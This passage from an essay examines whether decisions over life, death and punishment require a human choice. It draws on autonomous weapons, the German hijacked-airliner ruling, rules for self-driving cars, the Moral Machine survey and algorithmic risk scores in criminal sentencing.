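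A much lower and better-known figure comes from the American army historian S. L. A. Marshall, who claimed after the Second World War that no more than about a quarter of American infantrymen fired their weapons in a typical battle. Writers have often cited this as evidence that people naturally resist killing. Historians who later examined his papers found no sign that he had collected statistics to support the figure.

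Walzer's stories show that soldiers sometimes hold their fire, but they are better evidence of why than of how often. They come from men who survived, could write and thought the incident worth recording. A soldier who shot a bathing enemy and forgot about it left no story, so we have no reliable estimate of how common such mercy is.

Shany and Shereshevsky might say that they need only the possibility of mercy, while Heller thinks that a mere possibility is too little to count against a weapon that might save lives. A simple calculation supports Heller. Suppose that each soldier who saw the man on the trench had a one in ten chance of sparing him. If five soldiers saw him and decided independently, all five would have to hold their fire, and his chance of being spared would be one in 100,000. The soldiers at Anzio talked it over and decided together, so the real chances may be better than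 this, but someone in view of a whole platoon still has little reason to hope for mercy.

### The talks at the United Nations

In 2019 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called machines with the power to kill without human involvement "morally repugnant" and said that international law should prohibit them. Leveringhaus objects that moral repugnance alone doesn't justify a legal ban, and he doubts that these weapons are repugnant in themselves. His own worry is more practical and has nothing to do with whether a choice is open. He expects that for the foreseeable future armies will use these weapons against tanks, submarines and radar stations, because machines can't reliably tell a soldier from a civilian. Even then, an autonomous tank could run over a civilian on the way to its target, and nobody may be able to switch off a submarine that is still hunting after the war has ended.

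States have discussed autonomous weapons mainly in a group of government experts, set up in 2016 under a treaty that restricts certain conventional weapons. In 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed that the group negotiate a binding agreement to ensure meaningful human control. In 2019 the group instead agreed on eleven non-binding guiding principles. Shany and Shereshevsky find that two of them allude to human control, but only vaguely. One requires states to ensure accountability through "a responsible chain of human command and control". This addresses the worry about responsibility gaps but not the worry about dignity.

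Support for some kind of control has grown since then. In October 2022 seventy states, including the United States and the United Kingdom, made a joint statement on autonomous weapons at the UN General Assembly, but as Heller notes, they disagreed about what meaningful human control requires. The group of experts produced a revised draft text in November 2024. In 2025, Shany and Shereshevsky thought the group was unlikely to agree on a new treaty.

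The Human Rights Committee, the UN body that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, came closer to the arguments about mercy. In its general comment on the right to life, adopted while Shany was a member, the committee says that autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raise difficult legal and ethical questions. The sentence leaves those questions open, and it mentions compassion and judgment but not choice.

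Shany and Shereshevsky therefore look for a legal basis in broader principles. The Martens clause, which is more than a century old, appeals to "the laws of humanity, and the dictates of the public conscience" in cases that treaties do not cover. They think human rights law, with its concern for dignity, offers even more support. But they warn that important states may ignore a duty that lawyers derive from general principles. In 2009 the International Committee of the Red Cross argued from humanity and military necessity that soldiers should use the least harmful means available, even against lawful targets. Important states and legal commentators largely rejected that duty, which would have protected many of Walzer's naked soldiers, since an army can often capture a man who is bathing.

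## The hijacked airliner, the self-driving car and rules written in advance

A commander who sets his weapons not to attack fleeing soldiers makes a rule before he knows whom it will affect. The German parliament once made such a rule about whom the state could kill.

On 5 January 2003 an armed man hijacked a light aircraft, circled above the banking district of Frankfurt and threatened to fly into the European Central Bank unless he could telephone the United States. The authorities evacuated the city centre while two fighter jets followed him. He was confused and acting alone, and he landed once he had been allowed to make the call. The German parliament had this scare and the attacks of 11 September 2001 in mind when it passed the Aviation Security Act of January 2005, which allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner.

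The power was narrow. The air force first had to try warning and rerouting the aircraft, and then forcing it to land or firing warning shots. § 14(3) of the Act allowed pilots to shoot only if these measures could not prevent the attack, the hijackers evidently meant to use the aircraft to kill people, and shooting was the only way to stop them. Only the defence minister or the minister's deputy could give the order. Six people who often flew complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that the Act let the state deliberately kill the victims of a crime. On 15 February 2006 the court declared § 14(3) void.

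Under the Act, a person would have decided each case after considering the particular aircraft, so the court can't have been objecting to the lack of a human decision.

### Why the court called the passengers objects

The passengers and crew of a hijacked airliner can't leave or influence what happens to them. The Federal Constitutional Court held that by shooting down the plane, the state would treat them as "mere objects in its rescue operation to protect others," decide on its own whether they live, and deny them the value that every human being has.

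The court also said that the state would be killing the passengers as a means of saving others. This doesn't fit the ordinary meaning of "means". In the footbridge problem, the man's body stops the tram, so the plan wouldn't work without him, whereas shooting down an airliner would stop the attack even if there were no passengers aboard. The court's broader idea is that the state may not dispose of innocent people's lives, whether or not their deaths are useful. In that sense, swerving a car into a bystander to avoid two other people also treats her as an object.

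The court had no objection in principle, however, to shooting down an aircraft with only attackers on board. The attackers can end the danger by turning away, and holding them to the consequences of their own plan respects them as people who make choices.

Defenders of the law replied that people who board an aircraft accept the risk that the state will shoot it down. The court called this "an entirely preposterous fiction". They also argued that the passengers would die anyway, but the court answered that a person's dignity doesn't depend on how long she has left to live. Finally, they argued that the state must protect the people on the ground. The court agreed, but held that the state may do so only by constitutional means.

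That last answer implies that the state faces no dilemma in the strict sense. Its duty not to kill innocent people limits its duty to protect others, so the two duties don't conflict. A fighter pilot watching an airliner descend towards a full stadium might still feel that he faced a dilemma.

The court also worried about mistakes. A pilots' association explained that a fighter pilot sees little of what is happening inside an airliner, and that the hijackers' aims usually remain guesswork until the end. The passengers might also do something that made shooting unnecessary. On 11 September the fourth aircraft crashed in Pennsylvania, possibly after passengers intervened. Like the prisoners who Pope Francis said could surprise us, the people on board have an open future, and that is a good reason not to treat their deaths as settled, whether a human or a machine decides.

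The judgment also rested on the ground that the constitution did not let the armed forces use military weapons in such an emergency. The court relaxed that limit in 2012 but has not withdrawn its reasoning about dignity.

### Excused afterwards or authorised beforehand

The court expressly left open how criminal law should treat someone who shot down a hijacked airliner anyway, or who ordered it. German criminal law distinguishes whether an act was unlawful from whether the person was culpable. A justification such as self-defence makes the act lawful, while an excuse leaves it unlawful but spares the person the blame.

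In a well-known example that the criminal lawyer Hans Welzel gave in 1951, a runaway goods wagon is heading for a station where a full passenger train is standing. A railway official diverts it onto a siding, knowing that the wagon will kill three workers there. Welzel argued that the official is not culpable. His judgment concerns one man in a terrible position, and it doesn't follow that the railway may write the diversion into its handbook.

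An excuse comes after the act, depends on what the person knew and the pressure he was under, and gives nobody else permission to do the same. By authorising the act in advance, the state allows everyone who holds the office to do it and tells the victims that the law permits their deaths. Under German law, people may defend themselves only against an unlawful attack, so someone whom the state may lawfully kill loses even the right to resist.

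Someone might object that if we would excuse every pilot who fired, it is hypocritical to forbid pilots to fire. The ban has real drawbacks, since it leaves the pilot alone with the decision and favours people willing to break the law. The reply is that the prospect of a trial gives the pilot a strong reason to be sure before firing.

The reply works only if the result of the trial is uncertain. In 2007 the defence minister, Franz Josef Jung, said that he would order a hijacked plane shot down despite the judgment, relying on an unwritten emergency defence. An association of fighter pilots advised its members to refuse. If ministers could announce such orders beforehand and count on an acquittal, the excuse would in effect become an authorisation. The openness that matters morally here is that of the trial's outcome, not of the pilot's choice.

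Many people don't separate the question of whether an act was wrong from the question of whether to excuse the person who did it. In Ferdinand von Schirach's play *Terror*, a pilot is on trial for shooting down an airliner with 164 people on board to save 70,000 in a stadium, and the audience votes on the verdict. When German television broadcast a film of the play in 2016, about 87 per cent of the viewers who voted acquitted him. Thomas Fischer, then a senior federal judge, complained that the play hid the possibility of calling the act wrong and still excusing the pilot. Some of those who voted to acquit may have thought the act was wrong but wanted to excuse him.

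### The commission's rules 8 and 9

A self-driving car's instructions have to be written before the accident, so they can't depend on an excuse granted afterward. In 2016 the German transport ministry (BMVI) appointed an ethics commission to work out what those instructions might be. Udo Di Fabio, a former Constitutional Court judge, chaired the commission, and its members included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, carmakers and a bishop. It published twenty rules in *Automated and Connected Driving* (BMVI, 2017).

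Rule 8 concerns choices between one human life and another. These depend on the particular situation, including unpredictable behaviour by the people involved, and cannot be "programmed such that they are ethically unquestionable." The commission then applied the distinction from criminal law, under which a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but "would not necessarily be acting culpably." Courts make this judgement afterwards, taking account of special circumstances, and the commission thought it would be hard to turn into a general instruction.

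Rule 9 prohibits any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental condition. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, though general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". Under the same rule, people who take part in creating traffic risks must not sacrifice those who don't.

The second and third of these statements are hard to reconcile, and the commission struggles to do so in the BMVI report. It accepted that the 2006 judgment binds lawmakers, but distinguished the airliner from a program written before anyone knows who will be hurt. Such a program could be in everyone's interest, as compulsory vaccination is, even though vaccines harm a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand. The commission still refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It suggested that the answer might differ if several people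 were already in immediate danger and the only question was how many would survive. It admitted that its members had not reached a consensus.

The commission also worried about the person in the car. In its example, a driver on a hillside road comes upon children playing and can either drive over the cliff or risk killing them. If a programmer has already made the choice, even correctly, the commission says that it "remains an external decision" and that the driver no longer governs herself. This argument concerns the dignity of the person deciding. It is persuasive if the question is whether she should give her own life, but much less so if she would choose to drive on, because the children have no reason to care whether the choice was hers.

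Another part of the report weakens the contrast between excuse and authorisation. The commission classified every killing by an autonomous vehicle as wrong, but it also compared the vehicle to an airbag. The manufacturer of an airbag that inflates badly and kills someone isn't liable if it took all reasonable precautions. That looks rather like an excuse promised in advance. But an airbag that kills someone has malfunctioned, while a car programmed to swerve into a bystander would be working as designed.

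### What the 2021 law requires of software

In 2021 Germany changed its road traffic law to allow vehicles without a driver in approved areas. A research paper from the Bundestag, the German parliament, describes the country as a pioneer in this kind of legislation. Under § 1e, the vehicle must have an accident-avoidance system that meets three requirements:

- The system must aim to avoid and reduce damage.
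- If it can't avoid damaging one of several different interests, it must take their importance into account, and human life has "die höchste Priorität", the highest priority.
- If it can't avoid endangering one life or another, it must provide for "keine weitere Gewichtung anhand persönlicher Merkmale", no further weighting by personal characteristics.

The law therefore adopts the commission's ban on weighing people by personal features but not its ban on offsetting victims. It doesn't say whether a car may hit one person to avoid hitting two. In the bill it sent to parliament, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), the Bundesregierung argued that any list of individual dilemmas would be incomplete, so it preferred general limits within which developers could set their programs. This is sensible drafting, but it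 leaves manufacturers to decide the hardest question.

An ordinance, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), closed one gap in the rules by forbidding a car to rank the safety of other people below that of its occupants. A Mercedes manager had said in 2016 that the company's cars would protect their occupants first, a remark the company later disowned.

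The law also requires a human supervisor, who can switch the vehicle off or approve a manoeuvre from a distance. But the vehicle must check any manoeuvre the supervisor orders. If the manoeuvre would endanger someone, the vehicle must not carry it out and must bring itself to a safe state. In that case the law lets the program override the person, which would be strange if a human decision always had a dignity that a program's output lacks.

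Von Ungern-Sternberg (2019), in *Tod durch Algorithmus?*, raises a different worry, that letting algorithms decide over life and death could look like official approval of the idea that some lives are worth less than others. This worry is serious for a program that prefers the young to the old, but less so for one that only counts people, because each person counts for one. Someone who rejects all offsetting of lives will reply that being counted isn't enough to give the person who dies equal treatment.

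### Two people ahead and one to the side

Suppose a car comes round a bend and two people are in its lane, too close for it to stop in time. If it stays in its lane, it will hit both, and if it swerves, it will hit one person standing at the side. We can compare a driver with two possible programs.

| | A driver's reflex | A rule that spares the larger number | A rule that ignores numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
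| What happens | Nobody can say beforehand | The car swerves and hits one | The car brakes in its lane and hits two |
| Who decides | The driver, if anyone does | The developers, within the law | The developers, within the law |
| When | In the last second | Months or years earlier | Months or years earlier |
| Could those at risk accept it beforehand? | They can accept only the general risk of human drivers | Yes, if they are more likely to be one of the two than the one | Yes, if never being singled out matters more to them than their own safety |

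Let *p* be a person's yearly chance of being one of the two people in the lane, and *q* her chance of being the one at the side. Her risk is *p* if cars stay in their lane and *q* if they swerve. Each such accident puts two people in the lane and one at the side, so the average *p* across the population is twice the average *q*. If nobody knows anything about where they will be standing, everyone halves their risk by agreeing to the rule that cars swerve.

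But people know something about where they will be. A cleaner who walks home alone at night might have a *p* of one in a million and a *q* of three in a million. The rule would triple her risk so that people who walk in groups could be safer. It would fail the commission's own condition that it reduce the risk "to every single road user in equal measure."

A defender of the rule could argue that if replacing human drivers cut the cleaner's total risk from thirty in a million to ten, she should accept self-driving cars even with the rule for swerving. She could answer that the same cars would be safer still for her without the rule, and that nobody has explained why she should bear extra risk for the others' safety.

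The argument from advance agreement also applies to the hijacked airliner, although the commission said that case was different because the state knows who will die. Parliament passed the Aviation Security Act before anyone had boarded, and the people who challenged it also spent time in cities where a hijacked aircraft might crash. If shooting down airliners saved more people than it killed, most of them could have reduced their own risk by accepting the Act. The court still wouldn't assume that they had consented. A minister can know that there are people on the aircraft without knowing their names, just as a car can detect someone at the side of the road without identifying them.

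Probability is a better reason to treat the cases differently. Shooting down an airliner kills almost everyone on board, while a car's manoeuvre changes several people's chances of injury at once. Suppose the two people in the lane would each have a 30 per cent chance of dying, and the one at the side a 70 per cent chance because the car would hit her faster. Staying in the lane then leads to 0.6 deaths on average and swerving to 0.7. The car would swerve if it were programmed to hit as few people as possible, but stay in the lane if it were programmed to minimise expected deaths. An instruction to reduce harm is therefore incomplete until someone decides which harm to count.

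Nida-Rümelin, who spoke to the commission about dilemmas, opposes all such calculations. He and Weidenfeld give the example of six people who step into the road without looking. A program that minimised injuries would steer into a pedestrian on the pavement, who would suffer for the group's carelessness. They also argue that if cars aimed for the vehicle that could best withstand a crash, people would have a reason to buy less safe cars.

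These are good objections to a program that only counts injuries. A more careful rule could avoid both by forbidding cars to leave the road or to aim at well-protected vehicles, but it wouldn't satisfy Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld, who object to weighing lives at all. They also claim that driver-assistance systems could provide all the safety benefits of automation while leaving the driver responsible. That seems doubtful, because some accidents happen when a driver is drunk or asleep, and a system that always overruled such a driver would be close to a self-driving car.

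### The Moral Machine

In 2016 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched a website called the Moral Machine, which asked the public what self-driving cars should do. Each visitor saw thirteen dilemmas in which the car's brakes had failed, and chose which of two groups would die. The groups differed in nine respects, including the number of people, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they were crossing legally.

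*The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), by Edmond Awad and colleagues, reported on nearly 40 million decisions from more than two million people in 233 countries and territories. The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. Countries fell into three broad groups, and the preference for the young was weaker in a group that included many Asian countries. People in countries with greater economic inequality more strongly favoured sparing people of high status.

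The public's wish to spare the young conflicts directly with the German commission's rule 9. Awad and colleagues thought officials who ignored such preferences would at least need to explain why, but they did not conclude that the law should follow those preferences.

John Harris, a British bioethicist, attacked the project in *The Immoral Machine* (2020). He accused the researchers of reasoning that if most people prefer an outcome, the public has agreed to it, and that this agreement gives manufacturers moral permission to build it in. Harris objected that a majority can't give away someone else's life, and that nobody had asked the people the cars would hit. His criticism is fair when applied to using the survey to write software, but less fair to the study itself, whose main purpose was to describe what people think.

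The design also influenced the answers. Visitors had to choose which group to spare, so those who thought age irrelevant couldn't say so. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2020) added the option of having the car treat everyone equally, and most people chose it when the groups differed in personal features such as age or sex. The public may therefore be closer to rule 9 than the original figures suggest. Visitors to the website were also disproportionately young men.

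People's preferences may also depend on whether they imagine themselves in the car. In an earlier study by Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan (2016), 76 per cent of participants in one survey thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But participants were much less keen to buy such a car themselves. This suggests that people can approve of a rule without being willing to live under it.

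Kazuhiro Takemoto (2024) later put similar dilemmas to language models. Like people, the models generally preferred to spare humans over pets and more lives over fewer, though some differed from people in other ways. Since people's answers change when the options change, a model's agreement with the 2018 results is weak evidence that it has judged well.

### The last second before a collision

Rule 8 contrasts a program with a responsible driver who can make correct moral judgements. A driver needs time to make such a judgement. At 50 km/h a car travels almost 14 metres in a second, roughly the time a driver might take to notice someone and start braking. If the two people are ten metres ahead, she hits them at full speed before touching the brake. A car that began braking after a tenth of a second, slowing by 8 metres per second every second, would still hit them, but at about 27 km/h. That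 difference in speed could easily matter more to them than any rule about numbers.

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld think people do deliberate in such moments, by seeing the alternatives flash before them without putting them into words. This may be true of someone who has three or four seconds, but it is hard to believe of a driver who has less than one. A driver who remembers weighing her options may be reconstructing what happened. Her reflex may still express her character, since a considerate driver slows down near a school. But then the morally important choice came earlier, when she decided how fast to drive, and a programmer can make that choice too.

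If drivers rarely make an open choice, it is misleading to compare them with Welzel's railway official, who saw both tracks and chose between them. Most drivers in an accident make no tragic decision that would need an excuse.

Refusing to program an answer doesn't avoid the problem either. A car with no instruction for the case of two against one will still do something, such as braking in its lane, and its developers can run a simulation to find out what. If they then leave it unchanged, they have adopted a rule. Leaving the choice to chance, as Grinbaum proposes, would also be a rule. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Clarity for the Automated Vehicle Ethics Debate* calls it futile to program a solution and advises developers to put all their effort into avoiding crashes. That is the right priority for engineers, but it leaves open what the car should do when it can't avoid a crash.

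The possible rules still differ morally. Braking in the lane selects nobody and leaves the danger where it already was, while swerving moves the danger onto someone who was safe. Many people think this difference matters, and the commission's ban on sacrificing uninvolved people reflects it. A manufacturer could therefore defend braking in the lane on its merits, but not by claiming to have left the decision open.

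### How operators describe unavoidable collisions

Companies that run driverless taxis seldom describe accidents as moral choices. Andrew Chatham, an engineer on Google's self-driving car project, said in 2016 that his team had never encountered a real trolley problem and that the answer would almost always be to brake hard. Swerving is often a poor alternative because a tyre's grip is limited, and grip used for steering isn't available for braking.

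Waymo, the company that grew out of that project, compares its software with a model of a driver who is always alert and watching the road. In 2022 its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Arizona and simulated how the model driver and the software would each have responded to another driver's mistake. The model driver avoided 62.5 per cent of the collisions, and the software avoided 75 per cent. In a later study of 56.7 million miles of real driving, they reported 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had. These are the company's own figures and cover only the places where it operates, but if they are roughly right, pedestrians in general have much more to gain from these cars than from any rule about whom to spare.

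Waymo gave a similar account of an accident in January 2026, when one of its cars hit a child who had run out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica. It said the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 before the impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. The child had minor injuries. The company's statement was about speed and reaction time, and did not suggest that the car had chosen between people. Critics could still ask whether 17 mph was too fast outside a school.

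An accident in San Francisco in October 2023 is better evidence for the commission's doubts about fixed rules. A human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi braked but ran over her. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi pulled over to the kerb, as it was designed to do after a minor crash, and dragged her about 20 feet. There was no dilemma, because the taxi plainly should have stayed where it was, as almost any driver who knew that someone was under the car would have done.

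## The defendant, the judge and the claim to a human decision

A driver in an emergency has about a second to react, whereas a judge can take weeks to decide a sentence. She can hear both sides, think about one person and write down her reasons, so a courtroom offers good conditions for the kind of open human choice that step 2 describes. Programs already have some influence there, because judges in many American courts see computer-generated risk scores before sentencing.

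### The score in Eric Loomis's file

The best-known challenge to such a score is *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, and charged him with five offences. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Under the plea agreement, the judge could still take the other three charges into account.

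The report prepared for the judge included scores from COMPAS, a program that the company Northpointe designed for prison and probation services. COMPAS uses a person's criminal file and an interview to compare him with a group of similar people. It then rates three risks from one to ten: offending before trial, reoffending in general and reoffending violently. Loomis's scores were high on all three. The report warned that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone should go to prison.

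The prosecutor asked the judge to use them anyway. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. He then imposed consecutive sentences of four and seven years, with six of the eleven years in confinement. The maximum was seventeen and a half years.

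Loomis argued that the score had violated his right to due process in three ways. He could not check its accuracy, because Northpointe treats its formula as a trade secret. He had a right to an individualized sentence, but the score described a group. And the program took his sex into account.

All seven justices rejected his appeal. On accuracy, they replied that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers in the report, such as the one recording twelve arrests, and could dispute the scores. This only partly answers his objection, because a man who knows what went into a formula and what came out can correct the number of arrests but can't object that the formula gives arrests too much weight. On sex, the court held that including it made the scores more accurate, and that Loomis hadn't shown that the judge relied on it. On individual sentencing, the court agreed that letting the score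 determine the sentence might be a violation, but thought that a judge who weighed the score with other factors would know more about the individual.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court also barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and required them to give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports must include a warning that some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk. But the court allowed judges to use a low score to divert an offender from prison, and for an offender on the borderline, deciding whether to divert him is the same as deciding whether to imprison him.

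The trial judge later said that he would have passed the same sentence without the score. If so, the program did Loomis no harm, but it is hard for anyone who has seen a score to know what he would have decided without it. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) points out that the developer of COMPAS says he did not design it for sentencing, and the UNC School of Law's *Algorithmic Injustice* argues that the court failed to protect due process.

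A judge chose Loomis's sentence, so the decision was not delegated to a machine. But his second complaint, that a court owed him a judgement about himself, resembles the objection philosophers now make to machine judges.

### Bearing the moral weight

Susienka develops that complaint into an argument for a right to a human decision:

1. We owe a defendant recognition respect because he is a person.
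2. If a decision may change his life, recognition respect requires a moral agent to bear its moral weight. She must endorse this judgement for this person, understand what it will mean for him and take responsibility for it.
3. A machine can't do this, because it has no self-consciousness or emotions and does not share human vulnerability.
4. So a machine's verdict denies him recognition respect even if it is correct.
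5. A judge who hands the verdict over gives up responsibility and lets her moral capacities weaken, which lowers her own dignity.
6. So in at least some high-stakes cases, people have a moral right to a human decision.

She distinguishes this loss from a responsibility gap. Even if someone is accountable for the machine's mistakes, nobody has carried out the duty the judge already had to this defendant. A court that sent every defendant to the same unbiased machine would treat them alike without recognising any of them.

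The argument depends mostly on line 2. Zając denied that an enemy has a right to have a soldier think certain thoughts, and someone could say the same about a defendant and his judge, but a judge is not under fire, and listening and giving reasons are part of her job. A bigger problem is that human judges often fail to do what line 2 requires. A judge who accepts forty guilty pleas in a morning may barely look up. Susienka says that such decisions ought not to leave us cold, so she should conclude that this judge wrongs the defendants too. Defendants would then have a right to a certain kind of attention, which a human judge would not guarantee.

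She also objects that a machine would judge her by her postcode and by what happened to people like her, and claims that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probabilities. That claim is too strong, because if nine in ten patients survive an operation, the next patient has a good reason to have it. A human judge who sees twelve arrests and expects a thirteenth is generalising too. The objection is more convincing as a point about the purposes of sentencing. Predicting crime is only one of them, and a statistic about what other men went on to do can't show what Loomis deserves for what he did.

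A judge could consult a program and still bear the weight of the sentence if she made the judgement her own. Susienka doubts that many would, because it is easier to go along with the machine. She quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung, who warns that human supervisors may become "moral crumple zones", whose main function is to absorb the blame. Judges in Virginia, however, did not simply defer to the risk scores that the state introduced. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2024) found that high scores led to longer sentences and low scores to shorter ones, but that judges seemed to use the scores less over time and remained lenient towards young offenders, whom the scores rated as high risk. Judges might find it harder to resist a program that proposed a specific sentence and gave reasons for it.

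In support of line 5, Susienka cites the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, who thinks that in a free society every statement of what the law requires raises the question of whether to follow it. A judge who has to imprison a woman under a harsh statute may resign or call for its repeal. If a program passed the sentences, fewer people would have to face what the statute does. This argument is close to Shany and Shereshevsky's about soldiers who might refuse to fire. It requires that the judge can respond to reasons against the law, but not that the judge's choices are undetermined.

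She allows exceptions. A society might reasonably accept machine decisions if the alternative is a long delay. She would also let defendants give up the right she defends and choose an AI judge, for instance because human judges have treated people like them unfairly.

### Judges who could stand in the dock

Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, contrasts a criminal sentence with a cancer diagnosis. A patient may care only that the diagnosis is accurate, whoever or whatever makes it. But he thinks a sentence from a robot judge, even a less biased one, sacrifices "the ideal of reciprocity among fellow citizens". He makes this argument on the assumption that each case has a single correct answer, so it doesn't need step 1.

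Tasioulas (2023), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that citizens use their reason to work out what the law expects of them, and judges use the same capacity to apply the law to them. He calls this a form of solidarity and adds two related considerations, explanation and answerability. A program might reach correct verdicts for reasons that don't justify them, just as an image program successfully distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the picture. A judge can also commit herself to upholding the law and answer for a particular sentence, while the responsibility of a program's designers is remote and spread among many people.

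He makes a similar point about mercy. A machine could pass the same lenient sentence as a judge, but it couldn't express the judge's thought that she might have ended up in the defendant's place. That seems true, but a prisoner who gets home two years early may reasonably care more about the two years than about what the sentence expresses.

Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson make that possibility of changing places central in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019). They argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should themselves be vulnerable to the same process. A juror who convicts a neighbour could be on trial next year, but a machine never could. Shared reason is not enough to meet this requirement, because an angel who understood the law perfectly and could answer for her verdicts, but was incapable of crime, would never be at risk of becoming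 a defendant.

Existing courts don't always meet this condition. The Privy Council in London hears final criminal appeals from several Caribbean countries, and most of its judges live under different laws. Even in Wisconsin, a defendant like Loomis may think his judge is very unlikely ever to be in his position. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could reply that the bare legal possibility still matters, because it gives judges a reason to want a fair process. But legislators who approved a sentencing program would have the same reason, since the program could one day sentence them. They could not, however, reconsider the program when they saw a particular defendant.

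### Huq's case against a general right

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the American legal scholar Aziz Huq considers four possible grounds for such a right: accuracy, a person's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the worry that machine decisions are not reasoned or individual enough, and harm to others. He concludes that none of them supports a general right. Susienka lists him among the right's advocates, but Cox, in *Hardwiring Hercules?* (2026), correctly reports that he rejects it. Huq proposes instead a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, which would have to respect due process, privacy and equality. In the ordinary statistical sense, a risk score is calibrated if its predictions match actual rates, so that about 70 in every 100 people given a 70 per cent risk of reoffending do reoffend.

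Huq's argument works well against a right that would cover every tax assessment and parking fine, but less well against Susienka, who claims a right only in some high-stakes cases. If being recognised by another person matters in itself, better calibration can't replace it. Huq could fairly ask how anyone would know whether a judge had given that recognition, since a tired judge and an attentive one may pass the same sentence.

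The legal scholar Eugene Volokh would let programs replace judges if they passed a legal version of the Turing test. According to *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (Tasioulas, 2023), a program would pass if its written judgments persuaded a panel of expert lawyers at least as well as human judges' do. Volokh's motto is that the result matters, not the process. But a bad argument can persuade a panel, and experts may disagree about what a good result would be in a hard case.

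### Hart and Dworkin on hard cases

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that some legal questions have no right answer until a judge supplies one. His example in *The Concept of Law* (1961) is a rule against vehicles in a park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it may not settle whether a child can bring a toy car with an electric motor. General words have a clear core and an uncertain edge, which Hart called open texture. At the edge, he thought, the judge has discretion and makes a small piece of law. Hart's view is a legal counterpart of step 1.

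Ronald Dworkin, an American who succeeded Hart in his Oxford chair, disagreed. He relied on *Riggs v. Palmer*, a New York case from 1889 in which a young man had poisoned his grandfather to inherit under the old man's will. The statute on wills did not exclude murderers, but the court refused him the inheritance because nobody should profit from his own wrong. Dworkin concluded that law contains principles as well as rules, and that judges must still follow the principles when no rule settles the case. He imagined Hercules, a judge of superhuman ability, who would find the decision that best fits and justifies the law as a whole. Dworkin thought that nearly every hard case has one right answer, even though able lawyers disagree about it.

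Dworkin's view makes a machine judge more attractive in principle, because a program might come closer than any person can to Hercules, his ideal judge. On Hart's view, when legal rules don't settle a case, there is no existing answer for the machine to find. If it decides such a case, it makes law, and a citizen could object that nobody gave it the authority to do so. That objection is about authority, and it would apply equally to a human official whom nobody had appointed.

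Sentencing is a difficult test for Dworkin. Wisconsin law let the judge choose any term up to seventeen and a half years for Loomis's two offences. Even someone who thinks eleven years was about right would hesitate to call ten years and eleven months a mistake. There may be no single right sentence, only a range within which no sentence is wrong, and the edges of that range may be vague.

### Building Hercules under moral uncertainty

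Cox is concerned that judges and engineers may not know what Hercules should do. She calls this normative uncertainty. It can arise even where there is a right answer, unlike normative indeterminacy. A judge may know every fact about an offender and still be unsure whether desert or public safety should come first. Cox argues that this uncertainty undermines one of the main arguments on each side.

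The first argument is that only human judges can explain themselves properly. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that justice requires prison and a 40 per cent chance that prison would be unjust. Wrongly giving probation would be a minor error, with a badness of 1, while wrongly imposing prison would be a grave one, with a badness of 10. The expected badness is 0.4 × 10 = 4 for prison and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for probation, so she chooses probation. In an ordinary judicial opinion, she would then argue that probation is right, although she thinks it probably isn't. Her published explanation would not match her real reasoning, even though that reasoning was sensible and free of prejudice. She could admit this in her opinion, but courts rarely write that way.

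The second is the argument that machines would make better decisions. Somebody has to define "better", and engineers usually give the machine a fixed objective. If they based that objective on the moral theory that seemed most likely to be true, the machine would imprison the offender in this example, because it would ignore how much worse one error is than the other.

Cox also says that simply picking an objective violates dominance, the principle that we should not choose an option that is worse than another on one view we take seriously and better on none. Suppose an offender equally deserves either of two sentences, but only one lets him keep seeing his children. A machine that considers only desert might pick the other sentence, though it is not better on any theory.

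This objection applies to a machine with one fixed objective. Another machine could store several theories, with a probability for each, and do the judge's sum, much as Wang's suggested program stores several weightings. Someone would have to supply the probabilities and decide whether a 10 on one theory means the same as a 10 on another. Human judges have no agreed way to make these choices either, but they can reconsider them for each defendant, whereas a program might apply one engineer's guess to thousands of people.

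### The same facts and different sentences

Defendants also have good reason to complain about human judges. In a study published in 1981, researchers asked 208 American federal judges to sentence the defendants in the same 16 hypothetical cases. All the judges agreed on a prison term in only three cases. In one fraud case, the average sentence was 8.5 years but the longest was life. In another case, the average was 1.1 years and the longest was 15 years.

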